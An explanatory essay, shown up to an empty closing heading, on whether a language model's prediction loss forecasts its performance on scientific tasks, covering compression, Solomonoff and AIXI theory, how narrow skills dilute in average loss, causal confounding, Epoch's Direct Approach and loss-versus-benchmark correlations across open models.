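# Does a language model's prediction loss predict its performance on non-linguistic scientific tasks?

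## Prediction loss and the scientific tasks it is asked to forecast

A large language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and computer code and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the fragments that actually come next. Prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment on average, so lower is better.

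Loss is an attractive measure of progress because it can be computed from text alone, without exam questions or graders. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that AI developers should compare their models by loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. An old theory that better prediction amounts to greater intelligence gives this proposal some support. If the theory is right, a falling loss should forecast success even at tasks very unlike predicting text, such as choosing a laboratory's next experiment. Whether it does is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on the choice of loss and task and on what "forecast" means.

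### Computing the loss by hand

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a piece of a rare word, or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute the loss with an example. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", the token that actually follows. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities assigned in this way to every token in the text.

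Suppose a text begins "The ice" and continues "melted very slowly", and the model gave the last three tokens the following probabilities as each came up.

| Token that came next | Probability p | −ln p | −log₂ p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| melted | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| very | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 |
| slowly | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |

The prediction loss is the average of the −ln p column, 1.386. It is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4, so the model's uncertainty was roughly that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 2 bits and the perplexity is still 2² = 4, because the choice of base changes only the unit of the loss.

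Because the loss is logarithmic, confident mistakes increase it sharply. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, 6.9 if the probability was one in a thousand, and infinity if it was zero. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, points out that a model that can never output the letter Z therefore has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise.

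Researchers measure loss on held-out data, which is text not used in training, since a model can score very well on a passage it has memorized. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero on held-out text, because writing is partly unpredictable.

### Why a predictor is also a compressor

The figure in bits is literally the size of a compressed file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes arithmetic coding, the method that turns probabilities into such a file, which is easy to follow on the ice example.

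The coder divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible next tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. "Melted" has probability 1/2, so its slice could run from 0 to 0.5. The coder keeps that slice and divides it the same way for the next token. "Very" gets a quarter of it, say from 0.125 to 0.25, and "slowly" gets an eighth of that, say from 0.125 to 0.140625. The final slice is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64 wide, and six binary digits, 001000, are enough to identify it, which matches the sum of the bits column in the table.

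To decompress, a second computer runs the same model, makes the same divisions and reads off which slice the number falls into at each step. This recovers the text exactly, but only if both ends use an identical model, tokenizer and coding settings, as *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) notes. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, and the whole message comes within about two bits of the ideal total, so better prediction produces a smaller file regardless of any theory of intelligence. One can therefore calculate the compressed size from the loss without building the encoder, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) explains.

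In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed a megabyte of 2026 news articles, published after the tested models came out. Plain text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard compression program gzip reduced this to 3.03, a small open model (Qwen3-0.6B) to 0.80, and a larger model from the same series (Qwen3-14B) to 0.60. But the receiver needs the model too. The small model's weights alone take up 600 megabytes, and Greene estimates that it would have to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of text before it beat zstd, a better conventional compressor than gzip, with the weights included. Prediction loss measures only how well a finished model encodes new text and doesn't count the model's size.

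### Putting different models on one scale

Loss per token is a poor basis for comparing models, because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In the ice example, a second model's tokenizer might split "slowly" into "slow" and "ly", to which the model assigns probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2. The total loss is still six bits, so the compressed file is the same length and the second model has predicted the text no better than the first. But the loss is now averaged over four tokens instead of three, so it drops from 2 bits per token to 1.5, and perplexity drops from 4 to 2.8.

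The remedy is to divide by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, use bits per character, which is the total bits for the text divided by its number of characters. "Melted very slowly" has 19 characters, counting the space before it, so both models score 6/19, or 0.32. Dividing by bytes, as Greene does, serves the same purpose, and *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* lists both among the known fixes. Huang and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens, because more context by itself improves a model's predictions.

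The choice of text also matters. Qwen3-14B's loss was 0.60 bits per byte on the news articles but 1.87 on *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a largely invented language. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, Paloma, that measures loss separately on 546 domains of English and code, because a good score on one need not carry over to another. Huang and colleagues found that the link between loss and mathematics scores weakened markedly when they measured loss on general web pages instead of mathematics papers. But Ivanov found that web text, code and a miscellaneous mix gave nearly the same results. The two findings are compatible if general-purpose models tend to improve on everything at once, because Ivanov looked at general reasoning models, while Huang and colleagues included some that specialize in code or mathematics.

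### Which model the loss describes

Pretraining produces a base model, which may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible text. Post-training, which is everything done after pretraining, turns the base model into one that follows instructions and works through problems. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model use it.

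A loss figure almost always describes the base model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki for Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Measuring the finished model's loss instead would not help much, because judged by loss alone, post-training would appear to make the model worse. According to *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), models that have gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback become worse at next-token prediction, and further fine-tuning does not fully restore the skill. These models concentrate probability on the kind of text they would produce themselves, which helps them write long answers but makes them worse at predicting text written by others.

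Scores on scientific tasks, by contrast, usually come from the post-trained model, often with tools attached. So a correlation between loss and scientific performance typically links the loss of a pretrained model to the scores of a system built from it through expensive and mostly undisclosed post-training.

### Scientific tasks by distance from text

Of these tasks, answering written questions is the closest to what models do in pretraining. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, draws on real examinations and textbooks. Huang and colleagues showed a model each question without the options, then checked which option the model rated the most probable continuation. A test run this way is very nearly next-token prediction on a selected kind of text, so it would be surprising if loss did not track performance on it.

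Predicting an experiment's result is a step further from predicting text. The model receives a description of a study and must give the outcome, such as whether a drug shrank tumors or by how much. The question and answer are both in words, but the correct answer depends on what happens in the experiment. Published papers contain many of the regularities that help a model predict results. But where the literature is wrong, a model that predicted it perfectly would be wrong too.

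Choosing the experiment is harder to connect to text prediction, because there is no outcome to match. A good experiment has possible results that would distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, and researchers can score a choice by its expected information gain, meaning how much it should reduce their uncertainty. A base model tends to produce the experiment that a typical author would have described next, which may be the most informative one available but will often be the customary or cheap one instead.

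For data that are not text, such as protein sequences or a planet's positions over time, "loss" can mean two things. It can mean a language model's loss on text, in which case researchers ask whether that loss predicts performance on the new data. It can also mean the loss of a separate model trained on proteins or orbits. In that case, the question is whether the model must capture anything about what the protein does, or the force that moves the planet, to predict the next item well.

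Delétang and colleagues found mixed evidence that skill at predicting text carries over to other kinds of data. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the specialized image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. But the same experiments included very small models trained only on Wikipedia. As these grew from 200,000 parameters (individual weights) to 3.2 million, their compressed Wikipedia text shrank from 30.9% to 17.0% of its original size, while their compressed images, already larger than the originals, grew from 194% to 216%. Among these small models, the one that predicted text best was therefore the worst at predicting images. Chinchilla is larger than these models and was trained on broader data, so the comparison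 cannot show which of the two made the difference.

### What "loss predicts performance" can mean

The phrase covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

"Predict" may mean that loss correlates with performance across models that differ in developer, design and training data. Huang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.93 between bits per character and average test score, where −1 would mean that every model lies exactly on a downward-sloping line.

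The claim that loss predicts performance may refer to a correlation within one family of models, which share a design, a tokenizer and training data and differ only in size or length of training. Such a correlation is easier to find because so much is held constant. It also transfers less well, because another family can perform better or worse at the same loss.

Forecasting from a model's loss how well it will do, before anyone tests it, is harder than drawing a line through models that already have scores. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked when OpenAI published its own loss figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. A developer may be able to extrapolate a test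 score along an existing curve without knowing at what loss a model begins to design useful experiments.

The strongest claim is that two models with the same loss perform equally well, regardless of their size or age. A high correlation does not establish this. If test scores across a set of models have a standard deviation of 17 points, a correlation of −0.95 still leaves a typical scatter of about 5 points around the fitted line, so models with identical loss will often differ by several points. Among the leading models alone, whose losses are close together, the same scatter can obscure most of the relationship.

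### Two trends that move together

Any two quantities that change steadily over the same years will correlate. For example, solar panel prices fell while language models' test scores rose, so the two correlate even though they have no plausible direct connection. Loss and scientific performance are more plausibly related, but their correlation has the same problem because both improve over time and with more computing power.

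Suppose a developer lowers its base model's loss by 0.05 every year. Separately, it gives the finished model more training in planning laboratory work, which adds ten points a year on a planning test. Across five yearly releases, the correlation between loss and planning score is −1. If the developer stops the planning training but keeps lowering the loss, the score stays the same. Loss therefore predicts the score only while both programs continue at their original rates.

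Ivanov looked for this by fitting the scores of 19 openly available reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to two variables: the base model's loss, corrected for tokenizer, and the finished model's release date. The scores came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The fit accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over this period, so by this estimate progress would have continued at about half that pace without any improvement in loss. This is direct evidence against the idea that models with equal loss perform equally well, but loss is still quite useful for forecasting.

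Nineteen models over eighteen months is a small sample, and release date is a proxy for everything else that improved over that period, especially post-training. Computing power is harder to control for. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and a bigger model may plan experiments better because it can do more computation per token, while its lower loss is just another effect of its size. A regression on loss and date cannot separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of size. That would require training models of the same size with identical post-training, varying only how well they predict text, and testing whether the better predictors choose better experiments.

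## Why better prediction might mean greater intelligence

The theory connecting prediction to intelligence is decades older than large language models. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in 1964. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later extended it into an ideal decision-maker, and Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, derived a definition of intelligence from the result. Pachocki's 2026 case for comparing models by loss is a recent version of this idea. In Hutter's mathematics, however, prediction is only half of intelligence, and the other half is choosing actions, as an experimenter does.

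### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

A common intelligence-test question asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. This formula and the rule of adding 2 each time both fit the data, so anyone who answers 10 is relying on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

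Solomonoff made "simplest" precise by treating explanations as computer programs. The ideal predictor takes a weighted average of the predictions of every predictor that can be written as a program. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its starting weight. Programs then gain or lose weight according to the probability they gave to the data so far.

As Delétang and colleagues explain, this mixture's total loss in bits on any sequence is guaranteed to be at most the total loss of any other program plus that program's length. If the best program for some data is 1,000 bits long, then after a million symbols the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most 1,000 bits, or 0.001 bits per symbol, and no one needs to know in advance which program is best.

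Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because no algorithm can find the shortest program that produces a given string. The length of that program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The weights the predictor gives to programs also depend on the programming language used to measure their length. The predictor is therefore an ideal that real systems might approach, and its guarantee does not apply to a neural network with a low loss.

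### Adding decisions to predictions

Informally, Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, an environment μ is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the agent's intelligence is

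Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

summed over all computable environments whose total reward is limited to 1. An environment that takes three more bits to describe counts for one-eighth as much. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in countless simple ones.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. It keeps Solomonoff-style weights over all the environments it might be in, works out what each course of action would lead to, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Solomonoff's predictor is the passive counterpart, which predicts a sequence without influencing it.

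One of Legg and Hutter's examples separates prediction from choosing actions. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and gets sixteen times the reward that resting would give on that turn. Two agents keep identical statistics about what follows each action, but one maximizes only the next reward, while the other maximizes the sum of the next two. The first agent stays at the bottom and scores lower, even though it predicts as well as the second.

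*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the definition's emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. This objection matters for science because a cell or a climate may have no short description. The definition is also hard to turn into a test because the measure can only be approached in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

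### A prize for compressing Wikipedia

Since 2006, Hutter has funded the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed piece of Wikipedia, originally 100 megabytes and now one gigabyte. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the program that unpacks it, so nobody can win by hiding the text in the program. In the contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter argues that better compression means better prediction, that predicting one's environment is key to acting well in it, and that decision theory supplies the rest of what acting well requires.

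Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the Hutter Prize record of 110.8 megabytes, or 0.89 bits per character, in September 2024, according to *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. It was still the best entry when Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asked whether a program that compresses the file better is more intelligent. Fraser suspects that recent entries are tuned to this file.

The contest's history gives some reason to doubt that better prediction means greater intelligence. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argued that a machine that knew the true probability of every string of text could pass the Turing test. It could compute the probability of each possible answer to a question, then give each answer as often as a person would. As a human benchmark, Mahoney used Claude Shannon's guessing experiments, which put the unpredictability of English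 between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 2007 an entry reached 1.319, and Baldrson, in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, predicted on the news site Slashdot that the next winner would probably reach human performance. The next winner scored 1.278 in 2009, within Shannon's range, but did so with a 17-kilobyte program for unpacking Wikipedia.

That program may not have matched people at prediction. Shannon's subjects worked with 26 letters and a space, while the contest file contains capitals, punctuation and a lot of easily compressed markup. Nobody knows what a person would score on it. Still, the episode makes it hard to link any particular ability to a particular number of bits. Legg and Hutter had already written that a powerful compressor might not be easy to turn into a general intelligence, and that a young child knows much about dealing with the world that doesn't help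 compress an encyclopedia.

The rules also exclude the models that now predict text best. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger than its rival, which saves 0.01 more bits per byte, would have to compress 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size.

### The neural-network versions

In a 2023 talk called *Compression for AGI*, the AI researcher Jack Rae argued that large language models are excellent compressors even when the size of the program counts toward the total. Greene explains how this works without sending the model's weights. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender compresses a batch of text with it, the receiver unpacks the batch, and both then train on it in the same way, so their networks stay identical. The total message length is the length of the training program, which is short, plus the sum of the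 losses on each batch before the networks train on it. On a plot of loss against training progress, that sum is the area under the curve.

By this measure, a huge network can be a compact description of its data if it learns quickly. How compact it is depends on the total loss over all of training, but developers usually report the loss at the end. Two models can reach the same final loss with very different total losses.

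Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that text is a kind of shadow cast by events in the world, so a model that learns to predict text must learn about those events. Yudkowsky (2023) quotes this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* and argues that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. His example is a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author can easily write the page by picking primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting it has to factor each number, which is much harder, because the number comes before its factors.

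Researchers learn the outcome of an experiment by running it, but a language model predicting the results section of their paper has to infer the outcome from the introduction and methods. The better the model understands the chemistry or biology involved, the more probability it can give to the right words. Human knowledge doesn't limit this improvement, since a model could keep lowering its loss by predicting results that surprised everyone in the field.

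Commenters on the essay accepted much of this but disputed how much it implies. Reaching the lowest possible loss may require factoring large numbers, but Yudkowsky agrees that GPT models will not learn to do that. A defender of the essay read it as claiming that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model passes human level. On that reading the argument is sound, but it doesn't show how low the loss must go before a model can predict experiments, or whether any model that people can afford to train will reach that loss.

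### Text models that compress pictures and speech

The best-known evidence that skill at predicting text extends beyond text comes from a study by Delétang and colleagues, in which Chinchilla 70B compressed photographs and speech. In the study's revised results, Chinchilla compressed photographs to 48.0% of their original size and speech to 21.0%. These figures are less favorable than those in the abstract, but still better than the results for PNG and FLAC. The revised results also allow a comparison among large models.

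| Model | Wikipedia text | Image patches | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 10.2% | 54.7% | 23.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

All three columns rank the four models in the same order. The rankings did not agree for the very small models trained only on Wikipedia, so the link seems to appear only with larger models and broader training data. Four models are a small sample, though, and model size could explain most of the pattern.

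It is also unclear how much a model has to know about the world to compress photographs. The researchers cut the photographs into grayscale patches of 2,048 pixels and fed them to the models as text, with one character per pixel. Because the models could handle only half of the 256 possible pixel values, the researchers stored the last bit of each pixel separately, so the models never processed an eighth of the data. Neighboring pixels in a patch usually have similar brightness, and a model that is good at picking up patterns from its input can use that without recognizing what the picture shows. When the researchers had Chinchilla 70B complete the right half of a photograph row by row, the result was incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's.

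Some of Chinchilla's success in the text column may come from memorization, because its training data included Wikipedia. Greene's tests on newer writing avoid that problem, but they cover only text, so they don't strengthen the evidence for pictures or speech.

### A scientific skill can vanish in the average

Yudkowsky's example of the results section relies on very few words. In a paper of 6,000 tokens, perhaps six depend on the experiment's outcome, such as those giving the direction of an effect or the first digit of a measurement. The others are mostly grammar, background and method, and average loss weights every token equally.

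If a fraction e of tokens need the skill, and a model improves by D only on those tokens, its average loss falls by e × D. Here e is 0.001. Going from a 50% probability to certainty on the correct answer to a yes-or-no question lowers the loss on that token by ln 2, or 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A model that learned to do this for every such result would therefore lower its average loss by only 0.0007 nats, and a slight improvement at predicting commas could lower it by the same amount.

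The same calculation in reverse gives an upper limit on a model's average excess loss on the tokens that need the skill. Excess loss is the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss any predictor could reach on the same data. If the average excess over all tokens is d, and a fraction e of the tokens need the skill, then in the worst case the model predicts every other token as well as possible and all of the excess falls on that fraction, where it averages d/e.

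| Average excess loss d | Highest possible excess on the skilled tokens (e = 0.001) | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 nats | Nothing: a random guess among 50,000 tokens costs at most 10.8 |
| 0.0007 | 0.7 nats | Roughly no worse than a coin flip on a yes-or-no outcome |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 nats | Probabilities close to the best possible |

Pinsker's inequality makes the last row more exact. The largest difference between the probabilities that two predictors give to any event, called the total variation, is at most the square root of half the excess loss. For an excess loss of 0.01, that limit is √0.005, or about 0.07. So if the best possible predictor gave a drug an 80% chance of working, the model's probability would on average be within about seven percentage points of that.

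A loss curve doesn't show d, a model's excess over the lowest achievable loss, because that minimum is unknown. Mahoney notes that there is no direct way to compute it for real text. The theory is right about models close enough to perfect prediction, which must be able to predict results wherever papers report them. But at an excess of 0.01, it is mathematically possible for a model to predict prose extremely well and still be useless for science.

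Real models are unlikely to be that lopsided. General improvements tend to help with many kinds of text at once, so average loss may predict scientific skill quite well without guaranteeing it. But this relationship would be an empirical regularity, and a change in training data or method could break it. Measuring loss on the outcome tokens alone would largely keep other tokens from diluting the result.

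### Predicting records and predicting interventions

A model that predicts records perfectly can still be a bad guide to action. Suppose a hospital has treated 200 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors tend to give a drug to the sicker ones.

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
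| All patients | 33 of 100 died (33%) | 18 of 100 died (18%) |

The drug helps both groups. If the treated and untreated patients differ only in severity, 45 patients would die if everyone were treated and 60 if no one were. But if the records leave out severity, a model reaches the lowest possible loss by predicting 33% mortality with the drug and 18% without it. These predictions are correct for the hospital's records, but someone who used them to choose treatments would withhold a useful drug. More records of the same kind would only make the model more confident in these predictions.

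The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued on these grounds that a system trained only to fit observed data cannot reason about actions and experiments, whatever its training objective. AIXI avoids this problem because it acts and observes the results, which a language model does not do during pretraining.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) answer part of this objection in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Much of what people write describes interventions. A report of a randomized trial, for example, contains experimental data, even for a reader who did not take part in the trial. A model might therefore learn how to experiment from such reports, then apply the method to a system that no report describes.

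To test this, the researchers built a simulated system of five variables whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used what it had found to push a chosen variable as high as possible. The researchers trained a neural network only to predict the expert's actions, in systems where variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. They then let the network act for itself in systems where D was the main influence on E. It experimented, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than the choices of simple rules based on correlations did.

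In a second version, five of the ten variables mattered in any episode, and a cue marked which five. The network learned to experiment only on those five, even when that combination of variables had not appeared in training.

The team also tested Chinchilla 70B, without further training, on a text-based game. Objects differed in color, shape and texture, and the model had to experiment to find out which property determined the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, while in the test the answer was the third. Chinchilla succeeded, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

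These results refute the claim that passive training can never teach a model to experiment, but they are much weaker evidence that lower loss leads to better experiments. The causal systems were small, the model picked from a short list of actions, and the researchers chose the prompt examples that worked best. They tested only one language model, so the study doesn't show how skill at experimenting varies with loss. The small network's training loss also measured how well it predicted an expert experimenter's actions, so e was essentially 1, whereas good experimenters explaining their choices make up a tiny fraction of web text.

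### People predict text badly and still do science

In 2007, people still seemed to predict text better than machines did. Legg and Hutter put the best compressors at about 1.5 bits per character that year and people at about 1. This fitted the theory that better prediction means greater intelligence, since people were also more intelligent than the machines. Language models have since become better than people at predicting text.

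*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 60 people guessed the next token in passages from the web and saw the correct one after each guess. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by current standards, beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

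Because accuracy is different from loss, the researchers ran another game to estimate human perplexity. Each of 54 players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one from a small model, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers estimated from 1,640 such comparisons that people had higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough, because players could choose among only 11 probabilities and some did not understand the scoring. Unfamiliar tokens also put players at a disadvantage. When the researchers counted only whole words, the accuracy gap narrowed considerably but did not close.

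So a low loss on text is not necessary for doing science. Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that this is because a person needs only one good continuation to write a coherent sentence, whereas a predictor must assign the right probability to every plausible one, including rare names and quirks of style. Much of a model's advantage over people in prediction may come from such details. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes a similar point about stored general knowledge and adds that a model can predict text better than people and still plan poorly.

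A defender of the theory can answer that text is the wrong test for people. The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes human brains as predicting their next sensory input. People may be very good at that, in which case the theory would fit them too. This answer is reasonable. But if intelligence goes with predicting one's own environment, then loss on web text measures intelligence only for systems whose environment is web text, and a laboratory is a different environment.

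This shows that no particular loss marks the point at which a system can do science. Loss and scientific performance could still be closely related among language models, which share a training objective and broadly similar designs.

### From loss to a scientific paper

Barnett and Besiroglu, two researchers at the forecasting organization Epoch, tried to find such a point anyway. Their paper *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) proposed what they call the Direct Approach. Its main assumption is that a model is at least as competent as a human professional if an expert cannot tell their work apart. For example, if an expert could not tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model would be able to do a scientist's work.

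Excess loss is also the average evidence per token, in nats, that an ideal judge has for telling human text from the model's imitation, so it determines how much text the judge must read. If the judge starts from even odds and reads until 90% confident, the expected number of tokens is about 1.76 divided by the excess loss. An excess of 0.01 gives about 176 tokens, or roughly a paragraph. Human judges notice less, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a "slowdown" factor. If the factor is 50, a human expert needs about 8,800 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper.

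The last step is to estimate how much computing power would bring the excess loss down that far. The estimate uses a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to a model's size and the amount of its training data. With the values fitted to the Chinchilla models in 2022, each tenfold cut in excess loss takes roughly three million times as much computing, although better algorithms can reduce that amount. Going from 0.01 to the 0.00001 in the dilution table takes three such cuts.

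Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimates highly speculative, and their inputs are very uncertain. The middle 70% of their distribution runs from about 10 to 289 for the slowdown factor, and from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length of text that a transformative model must sustain. They also present the result as a soft upper bound, since a model could become competent without imitating people well. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the outputs of its interactive version do not represent the authors' overall views on when transformative AI will arrive.

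Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the approach elegant and recommended publication, but questioned several assumptions. The scaling law has enough adjustable constants to fit past data even if its predictions are wrong. The calculation also treats language as ergodic, meaning that any long enough text is statistically typical of the whole, and Sempere wondered whether papers with new discoveries might be exceptions. Sempere also worried that a model's output could be nearly indistinguishable from human writing most of the time but occasionally be easy to identify.

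That last worry is the dilution problem again. Suppose the excess loss is 0.01 and all of it falls on one token in a thousand. An 8,800-token paper then contains about nine flawed tokens, which could be the ones that state the findings. A judge who absorbs a fiftieth of the evidence, spread evenly across the text, would have to read the whole paper before becoming suspicious. A specialist who goes straight to the findings might need only one sentence if they are absurd, but may have to repeat the experiment if they are plausible but false.

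## Loss and test scores across open models

A simple way to find out how well loss predicts performance is to measure many models' loss on the same text and compare it with their test scores. Researchers mostly do this with open models, whose weights anyone can download, because calculating loss requires the probability a model gives to every token. The tests are mainly written questions and programming problems. These are the tasks closest to pretraining, so they are the ones where loss should be most likely to predict performance.

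### A nearly straight line in 2024

The best-known comparison, by Huang and colleagues, covered 31 base models, of which 19 were general-purpose, nine were for coding and three were for mathematics. For each of three abilities, the team collected recent matching text, measured each model's bits per character on it, and averaged the model's scores on related tests.

| Ability | Text for measuring loss | Tests |
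|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU |
| Coding | 98 million characters from the code-sharing site GitHub, mostly Python | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, the mathematics part of MMLU |

Loss and average score correlated at about −0.95 in each area. The overall correlation of −0.93 covers only the general-purpose models, because the specialized ones were tested only in their own area. A straight line fitted to the overall scores had a typical error of 3.1 points, which is small given that rewording a prompt can move a score by two points.

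The correlation was weaker on some individual tests. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it was −0.88, probably because the average score was above 80%, which left little room for the models' scores to differ. On MMLU it was −0.89, but it strengthened to −0.93 when the team measured loss on textbooks, which resemble exam questions more than web pages do. When models solved arithmetic problems by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone.

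Two decisions helped make the line so straight. The team used only well-trained models, because weak ones produce noisy scores. It also left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, where they scored well above the line. Those models gave unusually high probabilities to even the hardest-to-guess tokens in two of the tests, which suggests that the questions were in their training data. Leaving them out is reasonable, since a memorized answer is poor evidence of mathematical ability, but predictions based only on their loss would have been much too low. DeepSeek's coding models also scored above their line. The team suspected that they had been trained on private data resembling the tests but could not confirm it.

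### What a curve does to a forecast

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, checked whether the linear relationship between loss and score still held for newer coding models. At first they found no clear relationship on the same three coding tests. They attributed this partly to base models often not formatting their code so that a grading program could extract it. Some developers had also included instruction-following data in pretraining, which raised their models' scores.

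To make the comparison fairer, the researchers briefly trained every model on the same 4,995 coding examples, stopping once almost every response contained usable code. On one test, the small model StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers before this training and one after. They then tested the models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several languages, and measured their loss on GitHub code newer than their training data.

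Loss again correlated strongly with performance, at −0.956, but this time with the logarithm of the score. Under this relationship, equal drops in loss multiply the score by the same factor, so better models gain more points from them. The fit's typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line, but the two are not strictly comparable if the first is in units of log score and the second in units of score. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study covered only a short stretch of the curve, which would look nearly straight.

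A line and a curve fitted to models' losses and scores predict similar scores within the range of existing models, but can predict very different scores outside it. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.6 bits per character scores 20%, and one with a loss of 0.5 scores 40%.

| Bits per character | Score if the line continues | Score if each 0.1 drop doubles it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 30% | 28% |
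| 0.50 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 80% | 160% |

At a loss of 0.55, between the two known models, the forecasts differ by two points. At 0.40 they differ by 20 points, and at 0.30 the curve predicts a score above 100%, which is impossible. Any real relationship must flatten before 100%, but scores from weaker models may not be enough to predict where.

The fit was also worse when Xuyang and colleagues looked at one kind of task at a time. It was especially loose for code repair and the database language SQL. On one multilingual test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters outscored an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family because it was better at C and C++. The researchers concluded that loss is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's score on any particular test.

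### Progress at a fixed loss

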